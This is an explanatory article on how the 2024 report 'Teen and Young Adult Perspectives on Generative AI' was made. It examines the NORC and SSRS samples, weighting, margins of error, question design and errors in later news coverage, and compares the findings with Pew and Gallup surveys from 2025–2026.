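# How the 2024 Hopelab, Common Sense Media and Center for Digital Thriving survey on generative AI was made

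## What is the report, and who made it?

*Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* is a 35-page report on how young people in the United States used generative AI in the autumn of 2023 and what they expected from it. Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Three organisations published the report on 3 June 2024: Hopelab, which works on adolescents' mental well-being; Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents and teachers on children's media; and the Center for Digital Thriving, a research centre at the Harvard Graduate School of Education.

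The report's first and most quoted finding is that 51% of people aged 14 to 22 had used generative AI at some point, but only 4% used it "almost daily or every day". Another 41% had never used it, and 8% did not know what such tools were. A third of those who had used it (17% of everyone surveyed) had tried it only once or twice. When asked about the next ten years, 41% expected generative AI to affect their own lives both for better and for worse, 19% expected mostly harm and 16% mostly good.

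The fieldwork ended about two weeks before ChatGPT's first anniversary, so these figures are out of date. In the autumn of 2025, a Pew Research Center survey of American teens aged 13 to 17 found that nearly two-thirds had used AI chatbots and about three in ten used them daily, according to *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026). The gap between the two surveys is a poor measure of growth, because Pew asked a different age group about a narrower set of tools, but it is large enough that the 4% should not be treated as current.

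### Two surveys, neither of them mainly about AI

All the report's percentages come from a survey of 1,274 people aged 14 to 22, which NORC ran for Hopelab and Common Sense Media. NORC is a research institution at the University of Chicago that has conducted surveys since 1941. The quotations about what excites and worries young people come from the same survey. Those about what teens want adults to know come from a separate survey of 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17, which SSRS, a survey and market research company in Pennsylvania, ran for Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Thriving. The report keeps the two sets of answers apart, basing six of its seven key findings on the 14–22 survey and the last on the 13–17 survey.

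The 14–22 survey was the third wave of a series on digital technology and mental health that Hopelab started in 2018 with Well Being Trust, a national health foundation. Rideout and Fox, who designed the first wave, wrote in *Digital Health Practices, Social Media Use, and Mental Well-Being* (2018) that most research on digital health had dealt with adults, and most public debate about young people and technology had dealt with risks. They wanted to describe how teens and young adults looked for health information, used apps and experienced social media. They added a standard scale of depressive symptoms to compare people with and without symptoms. NORC surveyed 1,337 people for that wave. Rideout and Fox also invited respondents to describe experiences in their own words, as the later waves did, and received as many as 600 replies on a topic.

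Common Sense Media and the California Health Care Foundation joined Hopelab for the second wave, in the autumn of 2020. *Coping with COVID-19* (Rideout, Fox and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of 14- to 22-year-olds with moderate to severe depressive symptoms had risen from 25% in 2018 to 38% in 2020. The third wave began in October 2023. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Madden, Calvin and Hasse, 2024), published on 21 May 2024, reports its main results and puts the same share at 28%, close to its 2018 level.

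The AI questions were a short block in that third questionnaire, four with fixed answers and two that respondents answered in writing. The earlier waves predate ChatGPT, so the series has only one set of data on generative AI, though it can track depressive symptoms across five years. Because the questions were part of a larger survey, the report summarizes its method in only one page, and *A Double-Edged Sword* explains how NORC drew and weighted the sample.

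The 13–17 survey was part of a study of pressure and burnout. According to the Center for Digital Thriving's *Grind Culture* page, the idea came from the centre's teen advisors, who thought researchers had to look beyond technology to understand its connection with mental health. The centre carried out the study with Common Sense Media and Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy, and the partners published it as *Unpacking Grind Culture in American Teens* on 10 October 2024. Its main results, according to Common Sense Media's *New Survey Shows Young People Are Under Pressure* (2024), were that 81% of teens felt some negative pressure and 27% were struggling with burnout. One question asked what adults should know about how teens use AI. The generative AI report included the answers in June, four months before the study came out, so it cites the survey as "forthcoming".

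The Center for Digital Thriving explained its contribution in its *2024 Impact Report*: "With genAI abuzz, we saw an opportunity to deepen youth insights" within the pressure study. People had been regularly asking the centre how to support teens' use of AI, and it regarded its material as a complement to its partners' research. This account was written afterwards for supporters, but it fits the dates. Both surveys were in the field in October and November 2023, so the centre cannot have written its question in response to NORC's results. The question mostly added topics that the 14–22 survey had not asked about directly, such as AI as a companion, its use in bullying, and its effect on how teens present themselves.

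### Who did what

The report ends with a list of contributors detailed enough to distinguish the partners' roles. The table groups these contributors by employer.

| Task | Main contributors | With support from |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the 14–22 survey | Emma Bruehlman-Senecal, Amy Green, Mike Parent (Hopelab) | Amanda Lenhart (Common Sense Media); teen and young adult advisors |
| Design of the 13–17 survey | Carrie James, Eduardo Lara, Beck Tench, Emily Weinstein (Center for Digital Thriving); Amanda Lenhart, Supreet Mann (Common Sense Media) | |
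| Data collection | NORC (14–22 survey); SSRS (13–17 survey) | |
| Quantitative analysis | NORC; Mike Parent, Amy Green (Hopelab) | Two more Hopelab staff; four Common Sense Media staff; teens and young adults |
| Qualitative analysis | Jayla Stokesberry, Amy Green (Hopelab); Beck Tench, Emily Weinstein, Eduardo Lara (Center for Digital Thriving) | Two more Hopelab staff; four Common Sense Media staff; Carrie James (Center for Digital Thriving) |
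| Writing | Amy Green (Hopelab); Beck Tench, Emily Weinstein (Center for Digital Thriving) | Three more Hopelab staff; four Common Sense Media staff; two more from the Center for Digital Thriving |

Nobody from the Harvard centre is listed under the design of the 14–22 survey or the quantitative analysis, but its staff make up three of the five main analysts of the written answers and two of the three main writers. NORC alone collected the answers to the 14–22 survey, but Hopelab's staff are listed at every other stage of the work on it. Only Green, then Hopelab's head of research, is listed as a main contributor to the survey's design, both kinds of analysis and the writing.

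Common Sense Media links the two surveys. Lenhart, its head of research at the time, was the only person on both design teams. Her colleagues Mary Madden, Angela Calvin and Alexa Hasse wrote *A Double-Edged Sword* from the same NORC data, but worked in support on the generative AI report. The list doesn't give their hours, so "support" could mean anything from a quick reading to weeks of work.

Summaries by outsiders tend to lose these distinctions. FutureEd's *From the Field*, for instance, credits all three organisations with surveying the 1,274 teens and young adults. Harvard's own article, *Students Are Using AI Already. Here's What They Think Adults Should Know* (Nagelhout, 2024), accurately calls the report "co-authored" by the centre, but it opens with "The world is changing", a teen's phrase from the 13–17 survey. Readers who find the report through that article may well have a different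 survey in mind from those who find it through a headline about the 51%.

### Money, and the partners' other work

Hopelab paid for the 14–22 survey, and Common Sense Media gave additional support for reporting the data, according to Madden and colleagues' notes on method. For the generative AI report, Common Sense Media thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Jennifer Caldwell and John H.N. Fisher. Caldwell and Fisher also underwrote *A Double-Edged Sword*. The generative AI report lists no separate funder for the 13–17 survey. The Center for Digital Thriving's founding donors are Susan Crown Exchange and Pivotal Ventures, an organisation of Melinda French Gates. Their grants support the centre as a whole. Later in 2024 the centre secured more than $1 million for its own AI programme, for which it thanks the John Templeton Foundation.

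The three partners all do more than research. Pam Omidyar founded Hopelab as a non-profit for young people with chronic illnesses, according to The Omidyar Group's *Pam Omidyar* page. Hopelab now describes itself as a "social innovation lab and impact investor". Besides doing research and giving grants, it invests in ventures that it expects to benefit young people, especially young people of colour and LGBTQ+ young people. Common Sense Media publishes age ratings and reviews, supplies lessons to schools and campaigns for laws on children's privacy and online safety. In 2024 it said it reached about 150 million users worldwide. The Center for Digital Thriving is part of Project Zero, a Harvard education research group founded in 1967. The center turns its findings into lesson plans, courses for teachers and guides for organisations that want young advisors.

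### From fieldwork to publication

NORC collected answers from 4 October to 14 November 2023, and SSRS did so in October and November. Common Sense Media and Hopelab published *A Double-Edged Sword* on 21 May 2024, and the generative AI report followed on 3 June. On 18 June, Common Sense Media and Hopelab published *Getting Help Online*, about mental health apps and online therapy. *Unpacking Grind Culture*, the last of the four reports, came out in October.

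Common Sense Media called *A Double-Edged Sword* the third report in the series on young people's mental health and, in *New Research Reveals How Young People Engage With Mental Health Apps* (2024), called *Getting Help Online* the fourth. The generative AI report came out between the two and has no number. Its publishers evidently considered it a supplement, the word Common Sense Media used for its findings in the launch press release, *New Report Uncovers Young People's Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024).

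The report was published nearly seven months after the last NORC interview. That is a long time in generative AI, though not slow for a survey of this kind. The report's conclusion includes a call for faster research funding than ordinary grant cycles allow.

### Survey terms

Both surveys drew on two kinds of panel, probability-based and opt-in. A *probability-based panel*, such as NORC's AmeriSpeak, is a standing pool of survey takers whom a research firm recruits by choosing households at random. According to the American Press Institute's notes to a 2026 survey, NORC draws households with a known chance of selection from a national list that covers about 97% of US households, then contacts them by mail, email, telephone or a visit. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, so nobody knows how likely any one person was to be selected.

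Firms often use opt-in panels when they need an *oversample*, meaning extra respondents from a small group, so that they can analyse that group separately. The group then makes up too much of the total sample. *Weighting* corrects this by counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population.

The *margin of error* is the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For the full sample of 14- to 22-year-olds, it is plus or minus 5.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the range for the 51% who had used generative AI is about 45% to 57%. "95% confidence" means that if NORC repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

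An *open-ended question* is one that respondents answer in their own words. The report uses three, two from the 14–22 survey and one from the 13–17 survey. The answers supplied the report's themes and quotations, but none of its percentages.

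## How were the 1,274 respondents chosen, and how precise are the percentages?

In the methodology pages of *A Double-Edged Sword*, Madden and colleagues describe three sources of respondents.

| Source | Ages | Respondents | How people joined the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriSpeak Teen (NORC) | 14–17 | 517 | NORC chose their households at random |
| AmeriSpeak (NORC) | 18–22 | 441 | NORC chose their households at random |
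| Dynata's opt-in panels | 18–22 | 316 | They signed themselves up |

All the teens came from a probability-based panel, while 42% of the young adults (316 of 757) came from opt-in panels. Any comparison between the two age groups therefore sets a random sample against one that combines random and opt-in respondents.

NORC recruits for AmeriSpeak in two rounds, according to the technical overview in NORC's *AmeriSpeak Teen Omnibus*. It first contacts households by mail and telephone, and about 6% join. It then picks roughly one in five of those that did not respond and follows up with a courier package, a larger payment and a visit from an interviewer. About 28% of these households join, and those that do make up 44% of the active panel. The second round matters for a survey of young people because households that join in the first round include too few young adults, Black and Hispanic people,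 and people on low incomes.

Dynata looked for more young adults at the intersections of race, ethnicity and LGBTQ+ identity. With its help the sample reached 346 Black, 375 Latino and 251 LGBTQ+ respondents, or 27%, 29% and 20% of the total, with some people counted in two groups. Madden and colleagues don't break these numbers down by source. Because Dynata was looking for people in these groups, the opt-in share among them is probably higher than 42%.

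Everyone answered online, and NORC obtained a parent's permission for each respondent under 18. Respondents could choose English or Spanish, but only two chose Spanish, so the survey is a poor guide to young people who prefer it. NORC paid $7 for a completed survey. In November, it raised this to $10 for 14- to 17-year-olds for the last two weeks of fieldwork. It then removed 44 responses from people who had skipped at least half of their questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or given the same answer to every question within each grid.

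### Response rates

A panel loses people at several stages, and the cumulative response rate multiplies the stages together. For young adults, 21.5% of the households that NORC approached had joined the panel, 78.9% of those had stayed, and 25.5% of the panel members whom NORC invited completed this survey:

0.215 × 0.789 × 0.255 = 4.3%

Teens had an extra stage, because a parent had to answer screening questions first, and 30.4% did so. More than half of the teens who got that far finished the survey:

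0.207 × 0.791 × 0.304 × 0.518 = 2.6%

Both rates are low even for AmeriSpeak, whose surveys typically reach 10% to 15%, according to NORC. The parents' stage accounts for much of the teens' shortfall, as the rate for the 2023 teens would be 8.5% without it. *Survey Methodology*, from the Associated Press and NORC's joint polling centre, gives a rate of 10.3% for a survey of teens in spring 2025, without a separate stage for parents. No such rate exists for Dynata's 316 opt-in respondents.

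A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't prove it. As the National Academies explain, the bias depends on how many people fail to respond and how much they differ from those who do. Before weighting, it is roughly the share of non-respondents multiplied by that difference. If the young adults who answered were 5 points more likely to have used AI than those who did not, a 4.3% response rate would make the estimate about 4.8 points too high. If the two groups were alike, nonresponse would not bias the estimate at any response rate. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, takes the same view in its *Response Rates Overview* (2022), which advises readers to look at other signs of quality, such as agreement with other research. The difference in AI use in 2023 is unknown, but it could well be more than zero, because people who often answer online surveys may also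 be quicker to try a chatbot.

### Weighting and TrueNorth

To correct for its three oversamples, NORC used a weighting method called *raking*. An analyst adjusts the weights until the sample has the right proportion of people of each age, then does the same for gender, which slightly upsets the ages, and repeats the cycle through every characteristic until they all match at once. NORC adjusted for age, gender, race and ethnicity, education (parents' education for teens), census region and, for young adults only, LGBTQ+ identity, so the raking did not control the share of teens who were LGBTQ+.

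Raking can't correct for characteristics not on the list. A 20-year-old who joins a survey panel for the rewards may differ from one of the same gender, ethnicity, education and region who doesn't. To address this, NORC uses TrueNorth calibration, which adjusts the weights of the opt-in respondents based on the answers of AmeriSpeak respondents.

NORC (2021) described the original method in a white paper. Analysts picked two to four survey questions on which the two samples disagreed, and divided respondents into 20 to 40 groups, such as Black men aged 18 to 34 with a degree. They estimated each group's answers with a small area model, a statistical technique for groups too small to measure directly. They then adjusted the weights of the combined sample to match both those estimates and census figures.

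Version 2.0, which NORC (2023) described three months before the fieldwork, uses an algorithm to find the characteristics that best pair respondents across the two samples, then matches each opt-in respondent to one or more similar people from AmeriSpeak. The AmeriSpeak respondents left without a match approximate the people whom opt-in panels miss. NORC uses the matched cases to model how likely each kind of person is to appear in the opt-in sample, and weights the opt-in respondents accordingly. Madden and colleagues describe TrueNorth in terms of small area estimation, which suggests the survey used the original version, but NORC was still using the same wording in 2025, so the wording doesn't establish which version was used.

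The weighting had little effect on the report's best-known figure. Of the 1,274 respondents, 632 (49.6%) had used generative AI, and weighting raised that share to 51%.

### The dispute over opt-in respondents

NORC's first argument for blending random and opt-in samples is cost. *Combining Probability and Non-Probability Samples Using Small Area Estimation*, by NORC statisticians Ganesh, Pineau and colleagues, cites growing demand for larger samples of small groups, which are expensive to reach by random selection. But NORC's *How it works* compares relying on opt-in panels alone to Russian roulette, because some estimates will be badly wrong and a researcher can't tell which.

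NORC tested the blended method in four case studies. On its measure of bias, opt-in samples with ordinary weighting scored 2.5 on average, and samples blended with TrueNorth 2.0 scored 0.5. Bias fell by about two-thirds for Hispanic and Black respondents and by about four-fifths for people aged 18 to 34. These are large improvements, though NORC sells the method. Because NORC compared blended samples with opt-in samples, the case studies don't show whether blending was better than Hopelab's alternative, which was to use the 441 AmeriSpeak young adults alone. That would have meant fewer respondents from small groups but no opt-in bias.

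The case against blending is strongest for the people Dynata supplied. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels against official statistics on 25 variables. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 percentage points for 18- to 29-year-olds, 10.8 for Hispanic adults and 7.2 for Black adults. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 3.6 to 3.8 points for the same groups.

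Much of the error seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They often answer yes whatever the question, and many claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for such people. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those claiming to be Hispanic.

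This is a problem for weighting, which assumes that people told the truth about their age and ethnicity. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that checks for speed and for identical answers miss most bogus respondents. NORC used both, along with a third check, to make its 44 removals. In Mercer's own sample of 11,114 adults, 18% failed at least one trap question, for instance by claiming to have visited the International Space Station. Trap questions and an automated screening service both improved the data without fully fixing it. Madden and colleagues mention neither, though Dynata may have screened its panel beforehand.

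None of this measures the error in the 14–22 survey. The Pew studies tested entirely opt-in samples, while only a quarter of NORC's respondents were opt-in, and Mercer's sample came from a different supplier. Having a parallel random sample is also an advantage because it can help detect bad opt-in data, according to SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*.

The findings on race are the most exposed to this problem. Among people who had used generative AI, 42% of Black respondents but only 7% of white ones had used it to make sounds or music, and 31% and 8% had used it to write code. People who tick boxes at random while claiming to belong to a sought-after group would produce such gaps. However, Pew found the problem concentrated among people who claimed to be Hispanic, and here the gaps are widest for Black respondents. Hopelab could check by comparing age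 groups, because none of the teens came from an opt-in panel. If the gaps were as wide among teens as among young adults, bogus respondents could not be the main explanation. The report gives these uses by race only for all ages together.

### What a margin of 5.9 points means

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion who gave a particular answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and for 1,274 people it is then ±2.7 points, less than half of the ±5.9 points that NORC calculated.

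The difference is due to the *design effect*, the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is (5.9 ÷ 2.75)², or about 4.6. For a question put to everyone, the survey is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 276 people (1,274 ÷ 4.6).

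That design effect is high. The average in NORC's four case studies was 1.6. The 2025 AP-NORC survey, which blended 719 teens from AmeriSpeak with 341 from an opt-in panel, had a margin of error of ±4.2 points, which implies a design effect of 1.9. Madden and colleagues don't explain the higher figure. Weighting down three oversampled groups must have contributed. AmeriSpeak's own design may have too, because people recruited in the second round start with weights about five times as large as those recruited in the first.

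Even the margin of error of ±5.9 percentage points depends on a statistical model. AP-NORC considers it reasonable to use standard methods for blended samples, but says there is "currently no statistically agreed upon approach to variance estimation" when a survey includes opt-in respondents. The margin also excludes errors that aren't due to chance, such as bogus answers.

The published margin applies to percentages near 50%. For the 4% who used generative AI daily, a sample of 276 gives a margin of about ±2.3 points, or a range of 2% to 6%. The Wilson method, which suits small percentages better, gives 2% to 7%. Daily use was clearly rare in late 2023, but the true share could have been half the published figure or well above it.

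Comparisons between groups are less precise, because each group is smaller than the full sample and both percentages are uncertain. The table applies the design effect of 4.6 to four differences between groups from the report. It assumes that the design effect is the same within each group, which may overstate the uncertainty for some of them, and that male and female respondents each made up half the sample.

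| Comparison | Gap | Margin in a simple random sample | Margin with a design effect of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white AI users who use it to get information (72% of 158, 41% of 225) | 31 points | ±9.5 | ±20 |
| LGBTQ+ and cisgender/straight respondents who expect mostly harm (28% of 154, 17% of 984) | 11 points | ±7.5 | ±16 |
| Teens and young adults with no opinion on AI's future impact (20% of 517, 14% of 757) | 6 points | ±4.2 | ±9 |
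| Male and female respondents who had ever used AI (53%, 48%) | 5 points | ±5.5 | ±12 |

Only the gap between Black and white users is larger than its margin in the last column. That gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 51 points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The LGBTQ+ gap, which is part of the report's fourth key finding, would exceed its margin only if the design effect for those groups were below about 2.2. The count of 154 LGBTQ+ respondents comes from the report's chart, but the methodology gives 251, and neither document explains the difference. With 251 respondents, the margin would be ±13 points, still wider than the gap.

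The gender gap in having ever used AI, 53% against 48%, is too small to be statistically significant even if the survey is treated as a simple random sample, unless rounding has hidden part of the gap. The report's first key finding calls the shares "similar" across genders, which is the safer reading, but a later page presents them as a gender difference.

### How the differences were tested

Madden and colleagues tested differences between groups at the level of *p* < .05, the same level used in the AI report. A difference counted as significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time between groups that were really alike. Neither document reports whether the tests allowed for the design effect.

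The published results suggest that the significance tests did not fully account for the design effect. The report treats the 6-point gap between teens and young adults as significant, but it would not be with a design effect of 4.6. The design effect is unlikely to come mainly from balancing the two age groups against each other. Teens were 41% of the sample and cover four of the nine years of age, so NORC had little to correct there. If the tests did not account for the design effect at all, and 4.6 is right for the groups compared, about 36% of comparisons between identical groups would appear significant instead of 5%.

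Neither document mentions a correction for multiple comparisons. The AI questions with fixed answers had 29 answer options in total. Comparing three racial groups in pairs, plus the two groups in each split by gender, age and LGBTQ+ identity, makes six comparisons per option, or 174 in all. Even with a correct test, about nine of these would reach significance by chance if there were no real differences. After a strict correction for the 21 racial comparisons of specific uses, even the 31-point gap would be borderline, remaining significant with a design effect below about 4.4 but narrowly missing significance at 4.6. Small differences between groups are best treated as hypotheses for later surveys to test.

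### Groups the survey could not describe

Even with oversampling, some groups were too small to analyse separately. Madden and colleagues left nonbinary respondents out of the comparisons by gender because there were too few of them, although the AI report quotes several. Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American respondents count towards the overall percentages but have no separate results. Of the 632 people who had used generative AI, 573 were Black, Latino or white, leaving 59 from all other groups combined.

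Analyses by LGBTQ+ identity exclude anyone who skipped a question on sexual orientation, transgender identity or gender identity, or who answered "I don't know" to one. Young people who were still unsure are therefore missing from both groups being compared.

The survey also has no usable measure of household income. Some respondents lived with their parents, some were at college and some were supporting families of their own, so Madden and colleagues could not find a consistent way to compare them. The AI report's conclusion lists unequal access for people of lower socioeconomic status as a concern for future research, but its data cannot show whether richer and poorer young people used AI differently.

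## How were the questions written, and what did they measure?

Hopelab commissioned outside researchers to design the first two waves of the survey, with little involvement from young people, but it wanted young people's help with the third. *Demystifying Youth-Engaged Research*, a case study that Winer, Bruehlman-Senecal and colleagues published in September 2024, gives the fullest account of how this worked. Two of its five authors also designed the survey, so they were describing their own work.

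By then, Hopelab had already set the research aims, the publication dates and the questions it had to repeat for comparison with earlier waves. It considered letting young people choose the questions and run the research themselves, but decided this did not fit its goals, timetable or resources. The youth advisory boards it could reach had too few LGBTQ+, Black and Latino members, so it recruited through two other organisations. Character Lab, which trained high school students to take part in research, gave it access to nearly 200 teens, and dscout, a user research platform, provided participants aged 18 to 22.

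The work began in March 2023 with 18 interviews, in which young people sorted cards naming possible topics by importance. One card read "Artificial Intelligence (e.g. ChatGPT)". Hopelab then drafted the questionnaire and showed it to focus groups with 10 people in total. Another 25 people tested the whole questionnaire online and commented in writing, and 11 more joined two final focus groups. Madden and colleagues report that the researchers spoke directly with 39 people, which is the total for these interviews and focus groups. Another 23 young people helped interpret the results, 17 in focus groups and six in interviews.

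Hopelab dropped its planned questions on virtual and augmented reality because young people said these had little to do with their daily lives. It also split a question about deleting a social media account or taking a break from one, because young people considered these very different steps. In a guide for evaluation interviews, Hopelab (2023) counted 29 questions in the final survey. About eight matched other organisations' surveys and seven repeated earlier waves, which left about 14 that were new or heavily revised. Hopelab credited all 14 to young people's input, but it got that number by subtraction and might have added or revised some of those questions anyway.

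In evaluation interviews, six young people said they valued Hopelab's response to their feedback and felt they had made a difference to the final draft. They urged Hopelab to keep updating the survey because the subject changes so quickly. The interview guide probably encouraged the favourable answers, because it instructed interviewers to tell young people about the 14 questions immediately before asking how they saw their input reflected in the survey.

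There is little evidence that young people shaped the AI questions in particular. The generative AI report attributes the content and wording of all its questions from the 14–22 survey to interviews, focus groups and testing with young people. In the one specific example Winer and colleagues give, the first focus groups helped Hopelab work out how to describe generative AI to respondents. No published account shows young people adding, removing or rewording an answer option in the AI questions. Hopelab's example in the Center for Digital Thriving's *Youth Voice Playbook*, a guide to involving young people in research, is entirely about social media. Hopelab also turned findings into mock newspaper headlines for young people to react to, but none of the eight that Winer and colleagues reproduce mentions AI.

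### The definition and the four closed questions

Before the AI questions, respondents read a short definition of generative AI and three examples: ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and "Photoshop AI". This introduction described ChatGPT at some length as a chatbot that could answer questions and have "human-like conversations" on almost any topic. The definition covered images and sounds as well as text, so retouching a photograph could count as using generative AI. But the questions about use named only ChatGPT, so some respondents may not have counted other tools they had used.

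| Question | Respondents, according to the appendix | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Q20: How often do you use generative AI tools? | Everyone | Never; only once or twice in my life; once or twice per year; per month; per week; almost daily or every day; I don't know what these tools are |
| Q21: What do you currently use them for? (select all) | People who had ever used them | Schoolwork; job; pictures; sounds or music; code; information; brainstorming; something else |
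| Q22: Why haven't you used them? (select all) | People who had never used them but knew what they were | Didn't know they existed; don't know how; no access; not helpful; not fun; inaccurate or biased; privacy; cheating or stealing others' work; other reasons |
| Q23: Will generative AI have a positive or negative impact on your life in the next 10 years? | Everyone | Mostly positive; both; mostly negative; neither; don't know or no opinion |

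The scale in Q20 was a poor fit for such a new technology. ChatGPT was less than a year old, so "once or twice per year" and "only once or twice in my life" described much the same behaviour. These two answers account for 24% of the sample, nearly half of the 51% whom the report counts as having used generative AI. Only 27% used it at least once a month. Somebody who used ChatGPT three or four times a week had to choose between "once or twice per week" and "almost daily".

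Some options in Q22 combine different objections. The 24% of non-users who ticked "cheating or stealing the work of others" could have been thinking of plagiarism at school or of companies using artists' work without permission. The answer "I don't have access", ticked by 10%, is also ambiguous. The report notes that some of these respondents may really have lacked access, while others may have misunderstood how to get it.

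### How many had not heard of generative AI?

The report's figure of 8% for people who did not know what generative AI tools were comes from Q20. The true figure was probably about twice that. NORC meant to ask Q22 only of non-users who knew what generative AI was, yet 20% of them ticked "I didn't know generative AI tools existed".

The two answers are compatible. A person who had just learned of generative AI from the survey's introduction could truthfully choose "Never", the first option in Q20, and would then go on to Q22. In all, 41% of the sample answered "Never", and a fifth of that is about 8%. With the 8% from Q20, the total is about 16%.

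The same calculation by race and ethnicity shows a larger gap in awareness than the published figures do.

| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used generative AI | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Did not know what it was (Q20) | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Answered "Never", then "didn't know" (Q20 and Q22) | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| Total unaware | 28% | 21% | 12% |

These totals are rough because they combine rounded percentages from a survey with a wide margin of error. Overall rates of use were similar, but the totals show that among people who had heard of generative AI before the survey, about two-thirds of Black and Latino respondents had tried it, compared with 57% of white respondents.

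The report's third key finding, on reasons for not using generative AI, is that 34% of those who had never used it thought it would not be helpful. This group includes people who had never heard of it and so had little basis for an opinion. If none of them ticked "not helpful", the share among non-users who had heard of it was over 42%.

### What counted as a use

Q21 asked what people "currently" used generative AI for, but NORC asked it of everyone who had ever used it, a third of whom had done so only once or twice. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once for a school essay might tick "schoolwork" because of that essay, or leave the box blank because they had since stopped. The appendix lists no option for people who no longer used it. The report does not distinguish current use from past use. In the text, 53% of users "are currently using it to get information", while the chart beside it shows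 what they "have used it for".

These percentages are shares of generative AI users, not of all young people. Among everyone surveyed, about 27% used generative AI to get information, 23% for schoolwork and 8% to write code. Users were asked about schoolwork even if they were no longer studying, and about jobs even if they had none, so neither percentage is a rate among students or workers.

The list had no option for company, advice, emotional support or fun, even though the introduction had presented ChatGPT as something to have conversations with. Anyone who used it in these ways could only choose "something else" and explain. Eight per cent of users chose this option, but the report doesn't include what they wrote. Two years later, Pew Research Center offered such options to teens aged 13 to 17. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% had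 used chatbots for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice and 47% for fun. Those figures can't be projected back to 2023, but they suggest that the 14–22 survey's percentages are not evidence that companionship was rare, especially as teens in the 13–17 survey mentioned it in their written answers.

### Who answered the question about the future?

According to the appendix, everyone was asked Q23, and the note under the main chart gives a base of 1,274. The text beside the chart contradicts this by limiting the same percentages to "those who have ever heard of generative AI".

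The number of respondents is consistent with either base. The chart comparing LGBTQ+ and cisgender/straight respondents covers 1,138 people, very close to the 1,142 who either had used generative AI or answered the question about why they had not. That would favour the narrower base, but the comparison also leaves out people whose identity was unclear from their answers, which could have reduced 1,274 to a similar number.

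The difference is small. If everyone had answered and the 8% who did not know what generative AI was had all chosen "I don't know or don't have an opinion", the share of the rest expecting both good and bad effects would be 45% instead of 41%, and the share expecting mostly harm would be 21% instead of 19%. The share with no opinion would change most, from 16% to about 9%. Q23 also determined who received the open-ended questions, since people who answered "neither" or "don't know" were not asked either one.

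### Errors in retelling

Secondary accounts omit several of these details. In Harvard's article, Nagelhout lists as a key takeaway that half of "teens surveyed" had used generative AI but few (4%) used it "frequently". However, 59% of the respondents were aged 18 to 22, and the 4% refers to daily or almost daily use. A further 11% used it once or twice a week. The mistake about age matters little here, because the report found no significant difference between teens and young adults in how often they used AI. It matters more when Nagelhout gives 28% as the share of LGBTQ+ "teens" expecting mostly negative effects, because the report has no separate figure for LGBTQ+ teens.

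Nagelhout also writes that Black and Latino young people were "significantly more likely" to use AI. The share who had ever used it was nearly the same among Black, Latino and white respondents, and slightly lower for Black respondents than for white ones. The report's significant differences were in weekly use (22% of Black, 18% of Latino and 10% of white respondents) and in what users did with the tools. Someone who reads only the article would probably conclude that white young people were less likely to have tried generative AI.

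Axios corrected its figures on schoolwork in *AI isn't a daily habit yet for teens, young adults*, but the corrected version is still wrong. The article first gave 40% as the share of all respondents who used AI for schoolwork, then as the share of white respondents. The 40% applies only to white respondents who had used generative AI. Of all white respondents, about 20% used it for schoolwork. The equivalent shares are about 30% for Black respondents and 24% for Latino respondents, where Axios has 62% and 48%. The report made this mistake easy to make, because the headline of its second key finding gives 53% and 51% for the most common uses without mentioning that these are percentages of users.

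### Comparison with later surveys

Two later surveys suggest how much AI use has changed since late 2023. Pew surveyed 1,458 teens from 25 September to 9 October 2025, and *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports the results on overall use. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers people aged 14 to 29. Gallup surveyed 1,572 of them between 24 February and 4 March 2026, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

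| | 14–22 survey | Faverio and Sidoti | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2023 | September–October 2025 | February–March 2026 |
| Ages | 14–22 | 13–17 | 14–29 |
| Subject of the question | Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT | AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai | Artificial intelligence in daily life |
| Non-users, including the unaware | 49% | 36% | 19% |
| At least weekly | 15% | – | 51% |
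| Daily | 4% (includes "almost daily") | About 30% | 22% |

Regular use clearly grew a great deal. Weekly use is the best measure because NORC and Gallup both asked about frequency and defined generative AI broadly. It rose from 15% in NORC's 2023 survey to 51% in Gallup's 2026 survey, or 56% among Gallup's school students. Part of the gap could come from Gallup's wording, since people may count more products as "artificial intelligence" than as "generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT". But NORC's daily-use category was broader, because it included people who used AI "almost daily", and its figure was still only 4%. Pew's and Gallup's daily-use figures, collected five months apart, differ by about eight points. That difference gives a rough idea of how much age and wording can matter, and it is far smaller than the gap between either figure and 4%.

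The share who had ever used AI is harder to compare because the questions differed. Pew asked teens whether they "ever use" a chatbot, and someone who had tried one once, long ago, could reasonably answer no. NORC counted that person as a user. The modest rise from NORC's 51% to Pew's 64% therefore understates the growth. Without the 17% who had tried generative AI only once or twice, NORC's figure is 34%.

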